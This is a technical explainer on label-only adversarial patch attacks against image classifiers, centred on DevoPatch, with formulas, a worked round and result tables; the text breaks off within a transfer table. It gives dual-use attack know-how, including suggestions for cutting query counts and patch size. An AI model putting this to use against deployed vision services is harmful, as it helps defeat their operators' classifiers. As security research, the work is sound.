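# Adversarial patch attacks that see only the predicted label

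## What the attacker can see and why a bare label is hard to search with

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "banana" or "toaster". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and researchers have known since about 2013 that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make a network return the wrong label. A picture changed in this way is called an adversarial example. In most early work, the change covered the whole image but was too faint for a person to notice.

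An adversarial patch is a plainly visible region, often a rectangle or a sticker, in an otherwise unchanged image. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Patch* how strong such a region can be. For a photograph of a table with a banana on it, the network VGG16 returned "banana" with 97% confidence. After they laid a printed sticker on the table, it returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had full access to the networks when they designed the sticker. An attacker who can only send images to a model and get back one label for each has a much harder job. Attacks under that condition are called label-only attacks, though many papers call them "decision-based" or "hard-label".

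### The patch as a formula

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, who present their work as the first on label-only patches, write the attacked image as

x' = (1 − M)·x + M·δ

Here x is the source image, the correctly classified picture that the attacker wants misclassified. M is the mask, a grid the same height and width as the image, with a 1 at every pixel under the patch and a 0 everywhere else. δ holds the patch's pixel values. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel, so the result takes its pixels from δ where M is 1 and from x where M is 0. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total), a square patch with sides of 71 pixels replaces 5,041, so its patch area (the share of the image that it covers) is about 10%.

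The attacker therefore has to choose both the mask, which sets the patch's position, shape and size, and the content inside it. How hard this is depends on the goal. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, the target class. An untargeted attack may produce any wrong label, so 999 of the 1,000 labels would count on ImageNet, the photo collection used in most of these experiments. Against the network ResNet-152, Chen and colleagues' attack, DevoPatch, needed patches covering on average 10.00% of the image for untargeted attacks and 23.78% for targeted ones.

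DevoPatch makes a new patch for each source image, whereas Brown and colleagues wanted a universal patch that works on many images, including ones the attacker has never seen. They trained it to raise the average log-probability of the target class over random pictures, positions, rotations and scales. They note that a reliable universal patch, aimed at a chosen class in a network they had not trained on, had to be much larger than an untargeted change to a single image.

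### What comes back from the model

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sort attacks by the information they use. An attacker who has the model can compute its gradient, which gives, for every pixel at once, the direction of change that most helps the wrong label. A score-based (or "soft-label") attacker has no gradient but receives confidence scores with each answer, and can estimate the gradient by trying small changes. A decision-based attacker sees only the top label. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead trains a substitute model and attacks that, hoping the result also works on the original.

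*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 164 attacks by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), separates services that return scores for every class from those that return scores for only the few most likely classes. It gives Google Cloud Vision as an example of a service that returns only the top scores, and a face-recognition tool that answers only "match" or "mismatch" as an example of one that returns a bare label.

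Researchers disagree about how often deployed systems return only a label. Brendel and colleagues hold that these systems rarely expose scores, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim about cloud vision services and biometric systems. Suya and colleagues find that most real prediction services return a few scores. Brendel and colleagues' own commercial test somewhat supports Suya's position, because the company Clarifai did supply confidence scores and the researchers withheld them from their attack. It seems safest to treat label-only results as a lower bound on what an attacker can do, since they measure attacks that use the least feedback any working classifier gives. An attacker gets the same feedback when an operator switches the scores off.

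### Success, area and queries

Researchers judge a patch attack by its success rate, its patch area (defined above) and the number of queries it uses. The success rate is the share of attacked images that end up with the wrong label the attacker wanted. A query is one image sent to the model and one answer received.

An attacker who covers the whole source image with a photograph of a toaster succeeds 100% of the time with one query, but this is unimpressive because the patch area is also 100%. Less extreme versions of this trade-off between success rate, query count and patch area appear throughout the published results. The figures below come from untargeted attacks on ResNet-152 in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The Hastings Patch Attack is an older method that pastes in single-coloured rectangles, and "candidates" are the trial patches that DevoPatch maintains at one time.

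| Attack | Success rate | Average patch area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings Patch Attack | 98.8% | 28.48% | 10,000 |
| DevoPatch, 5 candidates | 100% | 16.48% | 769 |
| DevoPatch, 30 candidates | 100% | 8.08% | 4,164 |

The rows have nearly equal success rates. The last two are the same attack with one setting changed, and they differ by a factor of two in area and more than five in queries. A claim that one method beats another on area therefore means little without the query counts, and the reverse is also true.

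Chen and colleagues average the patch area over successful attacks only, so an attack that fails on the hardest images leaves those images out of its average. They count queries only until the patch reaches its smallest size. A real attacker cannot know at that point that the patch won't get any smaller, and will probably keep querying for a while.

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, complain that researchers still rarely report success as a function of patch area. Their attack is score-based and targets object detectors, which locate and name several things in one picture, but it involves the same trade-off between queries and area. On the detector YOLOv5, a large patch of fixed size needed 133 queries and covered 14.8% of the image. A patch that started small and grew only when progress stalled needed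 1,079 queries and covered 8.3%. Elsewhere the paper gives a median of 49 queries for what looks like the same result, so the direction of the trade-off is more reliable than its size. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues multiplied queries by area to get a single measure, the large, conspicuous patch did better, which is a good reason to be wary of single measures.

Queries cost money and attract attention. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, calculated that a million queries to one Clarifai service would cost about $2,400 at the time. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, a pattern operators can look for. Researchers therefore set a query budget, the most queries an attacker may make before the attempt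 counts as a failure. Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, found that budgets of 10,000 or 100,000 were typical but limited their own attack to 1,000.

### The flat label

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a picture of a banana "toaster" and tries two small patches. The numbers in this example are invented, but the situation is typical.

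| Picture sent | Score for "banana" | Score for "toaster" | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source image | 80% | 2% | banana |
| With patch A | 71% | 9% | banana |
| With patch B | 82% | 1% | banana |

An attacker who sees the scores knows that patch A has more than quadrupled the confidence in "toaster", so they keep it, alter it a little and try again. A label-only attacker who makes the same three queries gets "banana" each time, so they cannot tell that patch A is progress and patch B is a step backwards. Even a patch that raised "toaster" to 44%, against 45% for "banana", would look like a failure because the label would still be "banana".

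With only labels to go on, the attacker's objective becomes a step function. Shukla and colleagues give theirs two values, −1 while the label is correct and 0 once it is wrong. The usual way to estimate a slope without a gradient is to nudge the picture, measure the objective again and divide the difference by the size of the nudge. Patch A gives a difference of seven percentage points when the attacker sees scores, but zero when the attacker sees only labels. Almost every nudge gives zero, because the top label changes only when a picture crosses the decision boundary, the border between images that get different labels. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) point out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that this leaves a combinatorial search, which is close to hopeless in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixel values.

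An attacker can rebuild a kind of score from labels. Once they had an image with the target label, Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to many copies of it and counted how many kept the label. A higher count meant that the image lay deeper in the target class. For targeted whole-image changes to an ImageNet classifier, their attack succeeded 99.2% of the time with a median of 11,550 queries when all scores were visible. With only the top label and its score, it succeeded 93.6% of the time with a median of 49,624 queries. With the top label alone, it succeeded 90% of the time with a median of 2.7 million. The label-only result comes from 100 images, while the others come from 1,000. Later label-only methods need far fewer queries, so the more than two-hundredfold gap reflects the methods of 2018 as much as the limits of labels.

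### Starting from the wrong label

Brendel and colleagues developed a better method, the Boundary Attack. It starts with an image that already has the wrong label and moves towards the source image, whereas earlier attacks started with the source image and looked for an alteration that would change its label. An untargeted attack can start from random noise. A targeted attack needs a target-class image, meaning one that the model already assigns to the target class.

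From there, the attacker starts each round with a random sideways step, which leaves the distance to the source image unchanged, and checks whether the model still gives the wrong label. If it does, the attacker takes a small step towards the source and checks again. The new image replaces the old one only if it passes both checks. Near a smooth stretch of boundary, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the algorithm shortens them. The search ends when the steps towards the source have shrunk close to zero.

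This avoids the problem of the flat label because the search reduces the distance between two images, which the attacker can compute without querying the model. The attacker queries the model only to check whether the latest move went too far. Close to the boundary, either result is plausible, so each query is informative.

In one of Brendel and colleagues' examples, the search began at an image of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only the cat, but the network still returned "Dalmatian". An untargeted attack on the network ResNet-50, however, took about 1.2 million queries on average to converge. The Carlini and Wagner attack, a standard gradient-based method, needed 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes.

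Cheng and colleagues kept the starting point and replaced the random walk. Their OPT attack looks for a direction θ in which the wrong label lies as close as possible to the source image, and it minimises

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λ·θ/‖θ‖) = t

where f returns the top label, t is the target class and λ is the distance travelled. Labels are enough to measure g. If the boundary lies somewhere in a stretch of length 1, ten yes-or-no queries, each at the midpoint of what remains, will locate it to within a thousandth. And g usually has a slope where the label had none, since tilting the direction a little moves the boundary a little nearer or farther. The attacker can then estimate that slope from small random tilts and walk downhill, at the cost of several queries for every value of g.

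OPT outperformed the Boundary Attack in some tests but not all. In Cheng and colleagues' untargeted tests on 100 ImageNet pictures, OPT reached an average distance of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, compared with 5.98 after about 123,000 for the Boundary Attack. In targeted attacks on small CIFAR-10 pictures, OPT did no better early on and finished slightly worse. The general approach has lasted. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still describes the usual label-only attack without a substitute model as a search that refines its direction from a point on the boundary, and Xu and colleagues minimise the same kind of distance as OPT, adding momentum to speed the descent.

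All of these attacks keep the change faint, and they measure its size by how far pixel values move. For patches, Chen and colleagues instead minimise the number of pixels that differ from the source, which is the patch's area. Under that measure, turning a pixel from black to white counts as much as shifting it by one shade, so the attacker can fill the patch with anything, including a piece of a real photograph.

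The other difference is that a patch attack can't blend images, because the mask takes each pixel entirely from either the source or δ. The Boundary Attack moves every pixel slightly closer to the source, and OPT searches along a straight line of blends between images, but a patch can shrink only by restoring whole pixels from the source. The same starting point still works. If every entry of M is 1 and δ is a target-class image, then x' is that image, with the wanted label and a patch area of 100%. The search then turns ones into zeros for as long as the label holds.

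An attacker who cuts a patch from an ordinary picture is at a disadvantage. When Brown and colleagues pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster as a control, it fooled the networks much less well than their optimised patches did. But they put it at random places on random images, while a label-only attacker can choose which piece to cut out and where to place it to suit one particular source image.

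## Shrinking a rectangle cut from a target-class image

DevoPatch, an attack by Chen and colleagues, uses a single rectangle to determine both which piece of the target-class image to cut out and where to place it on the source image. It pastes the piece at the same position it had in the target-class image and leaves the rest of the source image unchanged. DevoPatch looks for the smallest rectangle for which the model still returns the target class.

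### A patch described by four numbers

Two opposite corners are enough to fix a rectangle, so Chen and colleagues write each candidate patch as

v = {(i₁, j₁), (i₂, j₂)}, with i₁ < i₂ and j₁ < j₂

where i is a row of pixels, counted from the top of the image, and j is a column, counted from the left. The mask M is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside it. The attacked image is then

x' = (1 − M)·x + M·x_t

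This is the earlier patch formula with the target-class image x_t in place of the free content δ. Once the attacker has picked x_t, the four coordinates determine the patch's position, shape, size and pixel colours.

Cutting the patch from a target-class image makes the search much smaller. A colour image stores three values per pixel, usually with 256 levels (8 bits) each, so a patch of 71 by 71 pixels that can take any values holds about 121,000 bits. In a targeted attack, DevoPatch checks only whether each returned label is the target class, so a query yields at most one bit. An attacker would therefore need at least about 121,000 queries to be able to reach every possible pattern, even if the patch's position were already fixed.

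There are far fewer rectangles, about 6.2 × 10⁸ in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. This is 24,976², because there are 224 × 223 / 2 = 24,976 ways to choose two different rows and as many ways to choose two different columns. Identifying one rectangle takes just over 29 bits, so 30 yes-or-no answers would be enough if each answer halved the number of remaining rectangles. DevoPatch uses about 1,250 queries in targeted attacks, roughly 40 times as many.

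Much of that gap is probably unavoidable. To halve the possibilities with each query, the attacker would have to know what the label for one rectangle implies about the labels for all the others, and neural networks are not that predictable. A rectangle that shows only a toaster may work when a larger one that also includes the bowl of fruit beside it does not. An answer also provides a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If nine candidates in ten fail, the average answer provides less than half a bit. But some of the waste is avoidable, because DevoPatch keeps no record of rectangles that failed, so it can send the same one twice, and it uses queries on rectangles that are too large to be useful.

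A much simpler search might do quite well. If enlarging a successful rectangle never lost the target label, an attacker could start with the whole target-class image and move each edge inwards in turn by bisection, the halving search that OPT uses. This would take about eight queries per edge, or 32 in total, and would end with a rectangle that lost the label if any side were trimmed by a row or column. A smaller rectangle might still exist elsewhere in the image, and the assumption holds only roughly for real networks. Chen and colleagues compared DevoPatch with attacks designed for other settings and with ordinary differential evolution, but did not measure how much it gains over plain bisection.

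Describing a patch by four numbers also means that its contents can't be moved. Each pixel of the attacked image must come from the same row and column of one of the two pictures. If the toaster stands at the left of its photograph, the patch can show it only at the left of the source image, even if the banana is on the right. Moving the cut-out would require two more numbers, and the search would have up to about 50,000 times as many possibilities.

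### How the search runs

DevoPatch keeps a small population of candidate rectangles, ten by default, and tries to replace them one at a time with smaller ones. To compare candidates it needs a measure of quality, which in evolutionary search is called fitness. Chen and colleagues define it as

g(x') = the number of pixels in which x' differs from x, if f(x') is the target class; otherwise g(x') = ∞

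Here f returns the model's top label, as before, and a lower objective value is better. The value is infinite for any rectangle that loses the target label, however close it came to keeping it. Among rectangles that keep the label, smaller ones have lower values. As in the Boundary Attack, the attacker can compare rectangles without confidence scores.

The initial population consists of large patches that already succeed as attacks. For each candidate, the algorithm draws the top-left corner at random from a zone in the top-left of the image and the bottom-right corner from a matching zone in the bottom-right. The initialization rate, μ, sets the size of these zones. At Chen and colleagues' preferred value of 0.35, the first corner's row and column lie between 0 and 77 and the second's lie between 146 and 223. The resulting rectangles cover about 42% of the image on average, and all of them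 include a central block of roughly 69 by 69 pixels. Covering the centre probably helps because photographers tend to put their subject there, so the patch is likely to both show the target object and hide the source object.

A rectangle joins the population only if the model returns the target class for it. Otherwise, the algorithm draws another. After a dozen failures for the same place in the population, the algorithm shrinks the two zones to single points at the corners of the image, so the next candidate is almost the whole target-class image.

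The attacker then repeats the following round until the query budget runs out.

1. **Mutation.** Take the smallest successful rectangle found so far, v_best, and two others drawn at random, v_j and v_q. Compute v_r = v_best + γ·(v_j − v_q), where γ is a whole number called the mutation rate.
2. **Noise.** Add −1, 0 or 1, chosen at random, to each of the four coordinates, and correct any that have left the image or changed order.
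3. **Query.** Paste the resulting rectangle, send the image to the model and work out the fitness from the label.
4. **Replacement.** If the new fitness is lower than that of the worst rectangle in the population, put the new rectangle in its place. Otherwise discard it.

The defining operation in differential evolution is adding the difference between two candidates to a third, which makes the step size adjust automatically. Early on, the rectangles differ by tens of pixels, so the steps are large. As the population converges on one region, the differences shrink and the steps become fine adjustments.

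Chen and colleagues changed the standard recipe in several places. *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* (2020), which describes another attack based on differential evolution, gives the common form of mutation as

Γ' = Δ₁ + F·(Δ₂ − Δ₃)

where all three Δs are randomly chosen candidates and F is a scaling factor. DevoPatch always builds on the best candidate instead of a random one, which drives the search towards small patches faster but gives it less variety.

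The mutation's scaling factor also has to be a whole number, because pixel coordinates are whole numbers. Late in the search, two candidates often differ by a single pixel. With a factor of 0.5, that difference could round to zero, and the mutation would copy the best rectangle.

The noise replaces crossover, a standard step in which the new candidate takes some coordinates from one parent and some from another. Mixing coordinates this way could put a rectangle's top edge below its bottom edge. Small random noise rarely does this, and it still helps the search escape dead ends. When Chen and colleagues restored the standard mutation or the standard crossover, the patches shrank more slowly and ended up larger.

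### One round, worked through

Suppose the attacker is again trying to change the predicted label from "banana" to "toaster". The best rectangle so far has corners (60, 50) and (150, 140), so it measures 90 by 90 pixels, and the mutation rate is 1. This example applies DevoPatch's arithmetic to invented numbers.

| | First corner | Second corner | Patch area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rectangle so far | (60, 50) | (150, 140) | 16.1% |
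| Difference between two others | (2, −1) | (−1, −2) | |
| After mutation | (62, 49) | (149, 138) | 15.4% |
| Noise | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | |
| New candidate | (62, 50) | (148, 138) | 15.1% |

The new rectangle measures 86 by 88 pixels, or 7,568 in total. The attacker fills it from the target-class image and sends the result to the model.

If the label is "toaster", the fitness is 7,568. The new rectangle replaces the worst one in the population, and later mutations will build on it because it is smaller than the previous best. If the label is "banana", the fitness is infinite, so the attacker discards the rectangle and has one fewer query left. A third label, such as "lampshade", has the same effect as "banana" in a targeted attack but would count as a success in an untargeted one.

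The attacker could just as easily have drawn the same two rectangles in the opposite order. The difference would then have been (−2, 1) and (1, 2), and the patch would have grown to 16.9% before any noise was added. DevoPatch would still accept a patch of that size if the patch kept the label and the worst rectangle in the population covered, say, 18%. Accepting candidates that fall between the best and the worst keeps the population varied, which the search needs because it relies on differences between members.

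### What it achieved on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, spread evenly over the 1,000 classes. They paired each with a randomly chosen, correctly classified photograph from another class. The attacker had 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones.

They tested three kinds of network. ResNet-152 is a convolutional network, which combines information from small overlapping neighbourhoods of an image. ViT-B, a vision transformer, cuts the image into 16-by-16-pixel tiles and relates them using attention. Mixer-B also uses tiles but combines them with simpler layers.

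| Network | Success rate | Area, untargeted | Queries, untargeted | Area, targeted | Queries, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100% | 10.00% | 1,350 | 23.78% | 1,262 |
| ViT-B | 100% | 13.84% | 1,314 | 25.99% | 1,257 |
| Mixer-B | 100% | 14.76% | 1,337 | 25.54% | 1,275 |

The way the search starts nearly guarantees its perfect success rate, which makes that rate less impressive. Every rectangle in the initial population already has the target label, so an attacker who stopped right after initialization would also report 100% success. If random draws keep failing to produce such a rectangle, the algorithm falls back on practically the whole target-class image. After initialization, a new rectangle can enter the population only if it also has the target label, so the best rectangle always has it.

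The meaningful result is therefore the patch area. Several rival attacks in the same experiments use a patch of fixed size and can fail to find one that succeeds, so their success rates measure something different. Because DevoPatch succeeds on every image, its average area includes the hardest ones, but the average doesn't show how much the areas vary. A mean of 24% could come from patches that all cover about 24%, or from an even mix of patches covering 8% and 40%. The second case would be more worrying for anyone defending a system, because half of the images would be vulnerable to quite small patches. Chen and colleagues report the averages rather than the share of images on which the attack succeeds within a given area.

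The targeted patches on ResNet-152 cover 23.78% of the image, equal in area to a square with sides of about 109 pixels, nearly half the image's height and width. If such a patch shows most of a toaster and hides most of a banana, a person might also say "toaster", so it is debatable whether the network has made a mistake. The untargeted patches are more convincing as attacks, although a person would easily notice them too.

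Chen and colleagues conclude that ViT-B and Mixer-B are more robust than ResNet-152, and suggest that dividing the image into separate tiles limits the influence of any one region. The untargeted results support the conclusion about robustness reasonably well, since the patches had to be 38% to 48% larger. The targeted results support it less, because the gap is only about two percentage points, and randomly choosing new target pictures could alone move ResNet-152's average by up to 1.6 points. With only one network of each kind, it is also hard to tell whether the architecture or some other difference between the models is responsible.

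They also describe their targeted result, about 25% of the image after about 1,300 queries, as a lower bound on the area that such an attack requires. It seems to be an upper bound instead, because a successful attack with a 25% patch doesn't rule out a smaller one. Better searches can lower this figure but not raise it. Patches of other shapes might lower it further, since a rectangle has to include whatever lies in its corners. Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, use differential evolution to choose the masks and content of several irregular patches together, again without gradients.

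### Smaller patches for more queries

Chen and colleagues varied DevoPatch's settings one at a time on ResNet-152, which showed that smaller rectangles could be found. The success rate was 100% in every case.

| Setting | Area, untargeted | Queries, untargeted | Area, targeted | Queries, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 candidates | 16.48% | 769 | 29.47% | 739 |
| 10 candidates | 12.16% | 1,327 | 25.45% | 1,317 |
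| 30 candidates | 8.08% | 4,164 | 22.29% | 4,125 |
| Initialization rate 0.05 | 12.69% | 1,324 | 26.55% | 1,323 |
| Initialization rate 0.35 | 10.00% | 1,350 | 23.78% | 1,262 |
| Mutation rate 2 | 7.75% | 6,488 | 21.50% | 6,205 |
| Mutation rate 4 | 6.91% | 7,083 | 21.22% | 6,909 |

The three rows on population size use an initialization rate of 0.1. The other rows use ten candidates, and the mutation rate is 1 unless the table gives another value.

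A larger population produces a smaller patch but uses more queries, with diminishing returns. In targeted attacks, going from 5 to 10 candidates reduces the patch area by four percentage points and takes about 580 more queries. Going from 10 to 30 reduces it by another three points but takes about 2,800 more.

The initialization rate is the exception, because raising it makes the patch smaller with almost no drawback. At a rate of 0.05, the starting rectangles cover about 90% of the image on average and are much alike. At 0.35, they are less than half that size and differ more from one another, so the search starts closer to its goal and has more useful variation to work with. Raising the rate to 0.40 made practically no further difference, giving patch areas of 9.99% for untargeted attacks and 23.91% for targeted ones.

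The mutation rate has the most striking effect. Doubling it from the default of 1 to 2 reduced the untargeted area from 10.00% to 7.75% but took nearly five times as many queries. At a rate of 1, the population probably converges too early. Once all ten rectangles are nearly identical, the differences between them are close to zero, and the search can move only by random one-pixel shifts. Doubling the differences keeps the rectangles distinct for longer, so the search keeps finding improvements after the default version has stopped.

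The query counts fit this explanation. In the main untargeted experiment, the attacker was allowed 10,000 queries, but the patch on ResNet-152 reached its smallest size after 1,350 on average. Chen and colleagues correctly describe this as quick convergence. The higher mutation rate found smaller rectangles for the same task, though, so the default search had converged on a rectangle that was hard to improve by small steps. An attacker with queries to spare could use the higher rate, or perhaps restart the default search several times and keep the smallest result.

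The extra queries help much less in targeted attacks. Raising the mutation rate from 1 to 4 cut the untargeted area by almost a third but the targeted area by only about a tenth, from 23.78% to 21.22%. Rates of 2, 3 and 4 all gave targeted areas between 21.2% and 21.5%. This may be close to the smallest area possible for a single rectangle copied from a randomly chosen picture. If so, an attacker would gain more from changing the picture or the shape of the patch than from searching longer.

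Chen and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so their figures don't cover combinations such as 30 candidates with an initialization rate of 0.35. Each of these changes reduces the area on its own, so the combination would probably give a smaller area than the 8.08% in the table. They settled on ten candidates and a mutation rate of 1 to save queries, which is sensible if queries are limited, but it means their headline areas are not the smallest that DevoPatch can reach.

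Computing time is unlikely to limit an attacker. Sending 10,000 queries for each of 1,000 images took Chen and colleagues about 6.3 hours on one graphics processor, or 23 seconds per image. But they ran the model themselves, and an attacker using someone else's service would have to wait for its replies.

The last setting that they tested is how the fitness measures the difference between the attacked image and the source. Counting changed pixels is known as the ℓ₀ norm. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ₂ norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. The query counts hardly moved, but the areas did:

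| Network | ℓ₀ (untargeted / targeted) | ℓ₁ (untargeted / targeted) | ℓ₂ (untargeted / targeted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10.00% / 23.78% | 10.52% / 24.64% | 11.21% / 25.77% |
| ViT-B | 13.84% / 25.99% | 14.79% / 26.85% | 15.40% / 28.07% |
| Mixer-B | 14.76% / 25.54% | 15.29% / 26.32% | 16.39% / 27.42% |

Chen and colleagues explain that ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ favor placing the patch where the two images already look similar, and the search then gets stuck there. The ℓ₀ norm does better partly because it is also the measure of patch area. A patch that covers 11% of the image but blends in may well be harder to notice than one that covers 10% and stands out, so ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ could be the better choice for an attacker who wants to avoid human notice.

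### Queries that the attacker could skip

DevoPatch queries the model with every new rectangle before comparing the rectangle's fitness with that of the worst member of the population. But the attacker can count the changed pixels without a query, because the count depends only on the two images and the four coordinates, which the attacker already has. If the count is no lower than the worst fitness in the population, the algorithm will discard the rectangle whatever label the model predicts.

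The attacker can therefore count the pixels first and send the image only if the rectangle is small enough to be accepted. With the same random draws, this would change the number of queries but not the populations the search passes through or the final patch.

How much this would save depends on the stage of the search. At the beginning, the rectangles vary a lot in size, so many new ones are smaller than the worst and would still need a query. Near the end, the saving could be large. If all ten candidates have become the same square, the differences between them are zero and only the noise changes the next rectangle. Of the 3⁴ = 81 equally likely combinations of noise, 40 leave the area the same or make it larger, so almost half of the queries at that stage could not improve the patch. The saving on the published averages is harder to estimate, because they leave out queries made after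 the patch has reached its smallest size.

Label-only attacks on whole images offer a useful comparison. Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, present an evolutionary attack called DACES that deliberately leaves many of its candidates unqueried. It adds faint noise to the entire image and is untargeted. Its fitness has the same structure as DevoPatch's:

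F(x') = ‖x' − x‖₂ + l(x')

The first term is the straight-line distance to the source image, which can be computed without a query. The second is a penalty that is zero if the label is wrong (as the attacker wants) and very large if it is still correct.

DACES produces its candidates in generations, usually of 23. It draws them from a bell-shaped probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the fittest. To save queries, it starts by querying only the candidate closest to the source image. As long as that candidate gets a wrong label, DACES treats the others as mislabelled too, since they are farther away. Once the closest candidate gets the correct label, DACES queries roughly the closest 30% of each generation. When at least three-quarters of those get the correct label, the search has reached the decision boundary and guesses are no longer reliable, so DACES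 queries the whole generation. It can later drop back to 30%.

With this scheme, Duwe and colleagues could run 80% more generations on the same query budget. They tested DACES on seven ImageNet networks, using 200 images per network and 30,000 queries per image. Averaged over the networks, DACES kept the change smaller over the course of the attack than the four rival methods did. On the smaller CIFAR-100 images, two of those methods had better averages than DACES.

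DACES saves queries by guessing, so an unqueried candidate with the correct label escapes the penalty and can pull the search in the wrong direction. The damage is limited because the algorithm first queries the closest candidates, which have the most influence on the next generation. DevoPatch can skip queries based on pixel count without this risk because the count involves no guess.

Copying DACES's guesses into DevoPatch would be riskier. DevoPatch makes one rectangle at a time and uses the best one as the base for every mutation. If the attacker accepted a small rectangle without a query and it no longer produced the target label, every later candidate would build on a failed patch until an even smaller rectangle replaced it. The attacker would also lose the guarantee that the final patch works.

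## What the starting picture contributes

Most label-only attacks begin with a starting picture and then erase nearly all of it. DevoPatch keeps part of it, because every pixel of the finished patch comes from the starting picture, which is an image of the target class. A badly chosen picture could therefore leave the attacker with a large patch however long the search runs. Chen and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by replacing the photograph with a plain colour, with new photographs chosen at random and with photographs from the internet.

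### Colours, new draws and internet photographs

If the starting picture is a plain colour, DevoPatch pastes in a blank rectangle. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-152, this still worked on every image, except for 0.1% of images when the colour was yellow, but the patches had to be larger.

| Starting picture | Patch area, untargeted | Queries, untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of another class | 10.00% | 1,350 |
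| Yellow | 13.54% | 1,351 |
| Green | 13.68% | 1,297 |
| Blue | 13.98% | 1,334 |
| Pink | 15.06% | 1,380 |
| White | 15.26% | 1,404 |

A blank rectangle contains no object, so it probably works mainly by hiding part of the source image. Using a photograph instead makes the patch 26% to 34% smaller. The Monochrome Patch Attack, an older method that learns where to place a single-coloured rectangle, needed a patch covering 14.10% of the image in the same setting, about the same as DevoPatch with plain colours. The photograph therefore seems to account for DevoPatch's whole advantage in area over the older method, although DevoPatch's search still found its rectangles with far fewer queries.

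The targeted results for plain colours are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues report success rates of 0.07 to 0.12, in the same column as 100.0 for photographs. These can't be percentages of 1,000 images, since 0.07% would be seven-tenths of an image. If they are proportions, the rates are 7% to 12%, which fits poorly with the researchers' comment that plain colours have almost no success in targeted attacks. A rate near zero would make sense, because an almost entirely white image gets the same label whichever class the attacker wants, so the search would rarely find a rectangle to start from.

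To test how much chance affected their results, Chen and colleagues kept the same source images and randomly drew the target-class images five times. The average patch area was 9.86 ± 0.07% for untargeted attacks and 22.77 ± 0.60% for targeted ones. Their main results report the least favourable of the five draws for targeted attacks, 23.78%. They conclude that the choice of picture has very little effect.

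That is true of the average over 1,000 images, but it may not hold for a single image, because lucky and unlucky draws cancel out in the average. Averaging over 1,000 independent draws divides the standard deviation by √1,000, or about 32, so a standard deviation of 0.60 points between averages implies one of about 19 points for a single source image.

This estimate is rough because it rests on five averages, but the usual 95% range for it starts at about 11 points. The estimate also includes the randomness of the search and any effect of changing the target class between draws. Even so, it suggests that the average of about 23% mixes some quite small patches with some very large ones.

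If so, an attacker should try several pictures and keep the smallest patch. Chen and colleagues dismiss this idea as needing too many queries in practice, but by their own count, five targeted runs take about 6,200 queries, an eighth of the 50,000 they allow. Doubling the mutation rate takes about as many queries and reduces the area by only 2.3 points. If the areas for one source image follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11 points, the smallest of five patches would be about 13 points below the average, at roughly 10% of the image. Chen and colleagues could check this by reporting the smallest of the five patches they have already made for each source image.

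An attacker does not seem to need pictures from the collection on which the model was trained. In a test with 100 photographs from the internet, every attack succeeded on all three networks. Targeted patches on ResNet-152 averaged 25.55% of the image, against 24.10% with ImageNet photographs. On ViT-B the internet photographs gave smaller patches, at 26.34% against 29.80%, and on Mixer-B the two sources were within half a point of each other. If a single picture can move the area by 19 points, chance would produce gaps of two or three points between samples of this size. In practice, an attacker can probably find a picture with an image search and use one query to check that the model labels it correctly.

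### Is the new label wrong?

A targeted patch that covers nearly a quarter of the image may show a recognisable toaster. If the image also contains a banana, "toaster" is still a reasonable answer. Ordinary photographs can also have more than one correct label, and in *Are We Done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues found many such cases when they relabelled ImageNet's validation photographs. Chen and colleagues took their test images from the same set. If they had accepted any correct label for each attacked image, some of DevoPatch's successes might have counted as correct classifications.

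Chen and colleagues use Grad-CAM as evidence of what the network responds to. This technique uses a network's gradients to highlight the regions of an image that contributed most to a given label. It highlights the main object in the unaltered photographs they show, and the patch in the attacked images. They take this to explain why the attack works so well.

The maps can't show whether the label is wrong, because a network that had correctly recognised a toaster in the patch would produce the same map. But they are some evidence that a targeted patch does more than hide the banana.

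The transfer results are more informative. Chen and colleagues tested patches made for one network on the other two. For comparison, they used Brown and colleagues' gradient-based method to make patches with the same positions and sizes. Both kinds always worked on the network they were made for. The table gives their success rates on the other networks.

| Made on | Tested on | DevoPatch, targeted | Gradient-made, targeted | DevoPatch, untargeted | Gradient-made, untargeted |
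|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ViT-B | 10.4% | 0% | 7.5% | 5.3% |
| ResNet-152 | Mixer-B | 14.6% | 0.2% | 10.3% | 9.3% |
| ViT-B | ResNet-152 | 18.2% | 0% | 24.7% | 19.6% |
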